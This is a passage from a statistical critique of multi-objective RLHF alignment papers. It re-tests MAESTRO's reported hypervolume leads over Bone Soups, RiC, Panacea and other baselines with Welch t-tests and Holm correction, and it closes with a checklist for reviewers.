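The comparison includes five other methods, all built on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

- MORLHF trains a separate model for each preference setting.
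- Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user asks for.
- Bone Soups also blends models, but first trains each of them on a mixture of the objectives.
- RiC requests particular reward-model scores in the prompt.
- Panacea builds the preference weights into the model's layers and trains on weights drawn from a fixed distribution.

The study uses two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF (about 8,500 test prompts) and BeaverTails (about 3,000), and a set of 2,000 Reddit posts to summarize. Reward models based on GPT-2 score harmlessness, helpfulness and summary quality, while classifiers score humor and faithfulness.

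Lee and colleagues calculate hypervolume and three measures based on the weighted score, which is the average score at a setting, weighted by the preferences the user asked for. These are the weighted score's average over the settings, its value at the worst-served setting, and the gap between its values at the best-served and worst-served settings.

Only three pairs of objectives have reported hypervolumes, two from BeaverTails and one from summarization. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

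| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
| RiC | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 4.547 ± 0.493 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 4.464 ± 0.093 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |

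MORLHF is missing from this table. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it, but their evidence is a set of plotted fronts. The omission may be due to compute, since one sweep of eleven MORLHF models took about 102 GPU hours, so five seeds would have taken about 510, compared with 45 for MAESTRO. Still, a claim to match another method needs a non-inferiority margin and an interval, which a plot does not provide. The results for HH-RLHF and for three objectives also appear only as plots.

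### Testing the leads

Bone Soups has the second-highest hypervolume on every pair, so we start with it. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally between seeds. With five seeds each, it divides the lead by its standard error:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/5 + s_B²/5)

where s_A and s_B are the published standard deviations. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the standard error is √(0.221²/5 + 0.107²/5) = 0.110, so t = 1.115/0.110 = 10.2.

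| Objectives | MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups | t | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.115 (12%) | 10.2 | 0.84 to 1.39 | 0.00007 |
| Humor and helpfulness | 1.891 (27%) | 9.1 | 1.40 to 2.38 | 0.00003 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.008 (0.5%) | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.14 | 0.88 |

The first two leads are far larger than seed variation can explain, but the third is indistinguishable from zero. If hypervolumes are normally distributed across seeds, a new MAESTRO run would beat a new Bone Soups run on summarization about 53% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.008 would take about 1,250 runs of each method.

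There are twelve comparisons, four baselines on each of three pairs. Holm's method starts with a threshold of 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and ten of the p-values are below 0.0003, so they pass. The next smallest is 0.031 (t = 3.0), for the lead over RiC on summarization. This exceeds its threshold of 0.05/2, or 0.025, so the procedure stops, and ten of the twelve leads remain significant.

We could instead treat "highest on all three pairs" as one claim. That claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but MAESTRO has to pass all twelve tests, and it fails against Bone Soups on summarization. Lee and colleagues are right that MAESTRO has the highest observed average on all three pairs, but the evidence supports a real lead over every baseline on only two of them.

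Welch's test treats the runs of different methods as independent. If the researchers matched seeds between methods, we should test the differences within each matched pair, but the paper doesn't report results for individual seeds. The standard deviation of those differences must still lie between |s_A − s_B|, if the two methods' results are perfectly correlated across seeds, and s_A + s_B, if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

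On summarization, even perfect agreement leaves a standard deviation of 0.085 and a t-value of only 0.21, so matching cannot make the lead over Bone Soups significant. For the other two pairs, the least favorable case gives t-values of 7.6 and 6.5 (p = 0.002 and 0.003), so those leads hold regardless of the missing data. Of these four results, only the lead over RiC on summarization depends on the missing data, since its p-value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07.

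Two of the other three measures on summarization favor Bone Soups. Its worst-served setting has a weighted score of −0.184, against −0.282 for MAESTRO (t = 7.7). Its average weighted score is also higher, at 0.645 against 0.604, though this could be noise. The gap between the best-served and worst-served settings, where smaller is better, slightly favors MAESTRO, at 2.153 against 2.256, but that could be noise too. Panacea has the highest average weighted score, 0.670, but the lowest hypervolume.

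### What the seeds repeat

The paper doesn't explain what changes between the five seeds. If the seeds only change how a finished model samples its responses, the tests above apply to particular checkpoints, not to training methods.

The size of the spread across seeds suggests that training changed between them. If only the sampling of responses varied, and individual weighted scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, an average over 3,000 prompts and eleven settings would have a standard deviation of about 0.0055 across seeds. The published values for harmlessness and helpfulness range from 0.018 to 0.055 across the five methods, three to ten times as large. This evidence is indirect, and the paper should have stated whether training was repeated for each seed and whether that included the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

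The seeds probably all use the same test prompts, so the standard deviations leave out variation between prompts. With 3,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0 for the paired differences, this variation gives each difference in scores a standard error of 0.018. If both fronts extend about four units above the reference point on each objective, and every score shifts together, the effect on the hypervolume difference is about 0.018 × 8 = 0.15. Combining this with the seed variation raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.18, so the lead of 1.115 is still about six standard errors.

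### A reference point that depends on every method

Because the reference point depends on the worst score of any method, a single bad RiC setting can change every hypervolume in the table. It is unclear whether Lee and colleagues calculate the point once or separately for each seed, and whether they include MORLHF's scores. If they calculate it for each seed, the methods' hypervolumes within a seed depend on one another, but the limits we found for matched seeds already allow for that.

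As we saw earlier, lowering the reference point favors the method whose best scores on the two objectives have the higher total. Suppose Bone Soups' total is 0.5 higher than MAESTRO's. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the reference point would have to drop by 2.2 on each objective to erase MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume. That is a large drop, since a square with MAESTRO's hypervolume would have sides of only 3.3. On summarization, a drop of 0.016 on each objective would be enough.

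### Does any front dominate another?

Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO dominates RiC and Panacea on the dialogue task across all preferences. Checking this properly requires the score vector at each setting, which the paper shows only in plots. However, two published measures give some information about the ends of the fronts: the worst-served setting's weighted score, and the gap between that score and the best-served setting's. Adding the two gives the best-served setting's score.

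| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: worst | Best | Humor and helpfulness: worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| RiC | 0.02 | 2.19 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO does much better than the other methods at its worst-served setting, which its adversary is meant to improve, but at its best-served setting it beats only Panacea.

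On harmlessness and helpfulness, Bone Soups has an average weighted score of 2.41 at its best setting, while MAESTRO averages at most 1.92 at any setting. To dominate Bone Soups' model at that setting, MAESTRO's model would need a weighted score at least as high, but its score is lower by about 0.49 or more. This difference is at least nine standard errors, even if we combine the published standard deviations in the least favorable way. MAESTRO therefore doesn't dominate Bone Soups setting by setting. A MAESTRO model from a different setting could still dominate that Bone Soups model, but only if it scored much higher under that setting's weights than the MAESTRO model produced for them.

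The same argument counts against the claim about RiC, whose best-served setting averages 2.19, but the evidence is weaker because the difference of 0.27 could be as little as two standard errors. On humor and helpfulness, RiC's advantage at the top is too small to mean much. MAESTRO scores higher than Panacea at both ends on both pairs. This is consistent with dominance but doesn't prove it, because a weighted score can hide a loss on one objective.

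These figures may also explain why the paper calls MAESTRO "comparable" to Bone Soups on humor and helpfulness even though MAESTRO's hypervolume on BeaverTails is 27% higher. Bone Soups seems to score higher at the extremes, while MAESTRO offers better compromises between objectives. A user who cares about only one objective might reasonably choose Bone Soups.

### How the baselines got their settings

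A new method looks better when the baselines it is compared with have poor settings. All the methods here use the same base model and training data. MAESTRO, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups also use the same reinforcement-learning settings, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

Lee and colleagues had no Panacea code that would run in their setup, so they wrote their own version. They tried three learning rates and chose one using prompts separate from the final test prompts. They did the same for MO-ODPO, with more settings to search, but its models gave nearly the same trade-off whatever preference they received. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, which used a smaller model and shorter training than the original work. They leave MO-ODPO out of the main table, which is fairer than counting a failed reproduction as a loss for the method.

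The treatment of Bone Soups is harder to judge. Bone Soups has a parameter, β, that sets how far each of its models leans toward one objective. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 because, they report, the front collapsed at 0.6, the value its developers suggest. They don't say which prompts they used to choose 0.7. They also left out the final step, extrapolation, so the table compares MAESTRO with a reduced version of its strongest rival. They omitted the step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. That is a good reason to distrust the released tuning, but they could have tuned the step on their own validation prompts.

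Both methods were trained at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front at each, so its leads of 12% and 27% probably don't come from a poor choice of learning rate. MAESTRO was also at a disadvantage in training compute, with 8.95 GPU hours compared to at least 18.78 for Bone Soups. It is unknown how much the extrapolation step would reduce MAESTRO's leads.

The paper describes no separate validation data for choosing MAESTRO's own settings. For instance, the adversary's learning rate is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose those values. Another setting, which controls how sharply the adversary distinguishes good responses from bad ones, made little difference across four values.

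### Reporting in other papers

We could check this much only because Lee and colleagues published more than usual. They report standard deviations, include measures on which MAESTRO loses, and rescored the responses with held-out reward models. They also give several caveats. For example, they warn that a small gap between the best-served and worst-served settings can mean a model ignores the preferences, and they show a pair of objectives on which MAESTRO's front shrinks to a point. They also note that the runs in which changing the penalty for drifting from the original model improved the results had a larger allowance for drift, which might explain part of the gain.

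| Paper | Runs behind each result | Spread | Reference point for hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Five seeds | Standard deviation | Worst score of any method, less a tenth of the range |
| He and Maghsudi | Eight seeds for the smallest model, one for the two larger models | Standard deviation for the smallest model | No hypervolume |
| Xie and colleagues | Number of seeds not stated | None | No value given with the definition |
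| *APEX* | One run | None | Three different configurations |

PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, adjusts the weight on each objective during training. The paper compares it with MORLHF and with MGDA-UB, which also adjusts the weights. It uses eight seeds, a good number, but only for a model with 125 million parameters. The experiments on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters use one fixed seed because of their cost, so the results closest to practical use have no estimate of seed variation.

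The largest experiment rewards responses for being harmless and long. These are the test scores:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.284 | 9.084 |
| MORLHF | −0.131 | 5.350 |
| PAMA | 0.441 | 3.140 |

He and Maghsudi conclude that PAMA "effectively optimizes both" objectives. PAMA has the best score for harmlessness but the worst for length, with responses about a third as long as MGDA-UB's. None of the three methods dominates another, so all three are on the observed front. More seeds could make these averages more precise, but they already contradict the claim that PAMA is better on both objectives.

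Xie and colleagues say their method, UniARM, is significantly better than every baseline in hypervolume, but they give only one value per method and no significance test. Their hypervolume formula places the reference point above the scores, as in problems where lower is better, although their reward models give better responses higher scores. A reader would have to guess the value of the reference point and how Xie and colleagues applied the formula.

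The MAESTRO table gives a rough idea of how much a single hypervolume can vary. Across its fifteen entries, the median standard deviation is 2.6% of the mean, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.7%. Xie and colleagues report three leads for UniARM over PARM. By this standard, the 18.5% lead is more than four standard deviations and is probably real. The 9.1% lead, with a larger language model, is a little over two. The 5.4% lead, on three objectives, is about one and a half, so it could easily be luck. Because their training method and data differ from MAESTRO's, only repeated runs of UniARM and PARM could confirm which leads are real.

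### A checklist for readers and reviewers

1. Find out what each seed repeats. "Five seeds" could mean five training runs or five samples from one model, and the MAESTRO paper doesn't specify which.
2. Test the smallest lead as well as the largest. MAESTRO's lead of 0.008 on summarization counts toward "highest on all three pairs" but is no larger than noise.
3. Check that every method named in a claim has numbers behind it. MORLHF, which MAESTRO is said to match, has no published hypervolume.
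4. Look for the value of the reference point, and ask whether adding or removing a method would change it. UniARM's definition comes without a value, and MAESTRO's reference point depends on the worst baseline.
5. When authors claim dominance, compare the scores on every objective, especially at the extremes. PAMA came last on length, and Bone Soups beat MAESTRO at the setting it served best.
6. Ask who tuned the baselines, on which prompts, and whether any part is missing. Bone Soups competed without its extrapolation step.
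7. Check that the repeated runs cover the model in the main claim. PAMA's eight seeds apply only to its smallest model.
8. Treat "significantly" as an ordinary adverb unless a test or an interval comes with it. UniARM's 5.4% lead has neither.
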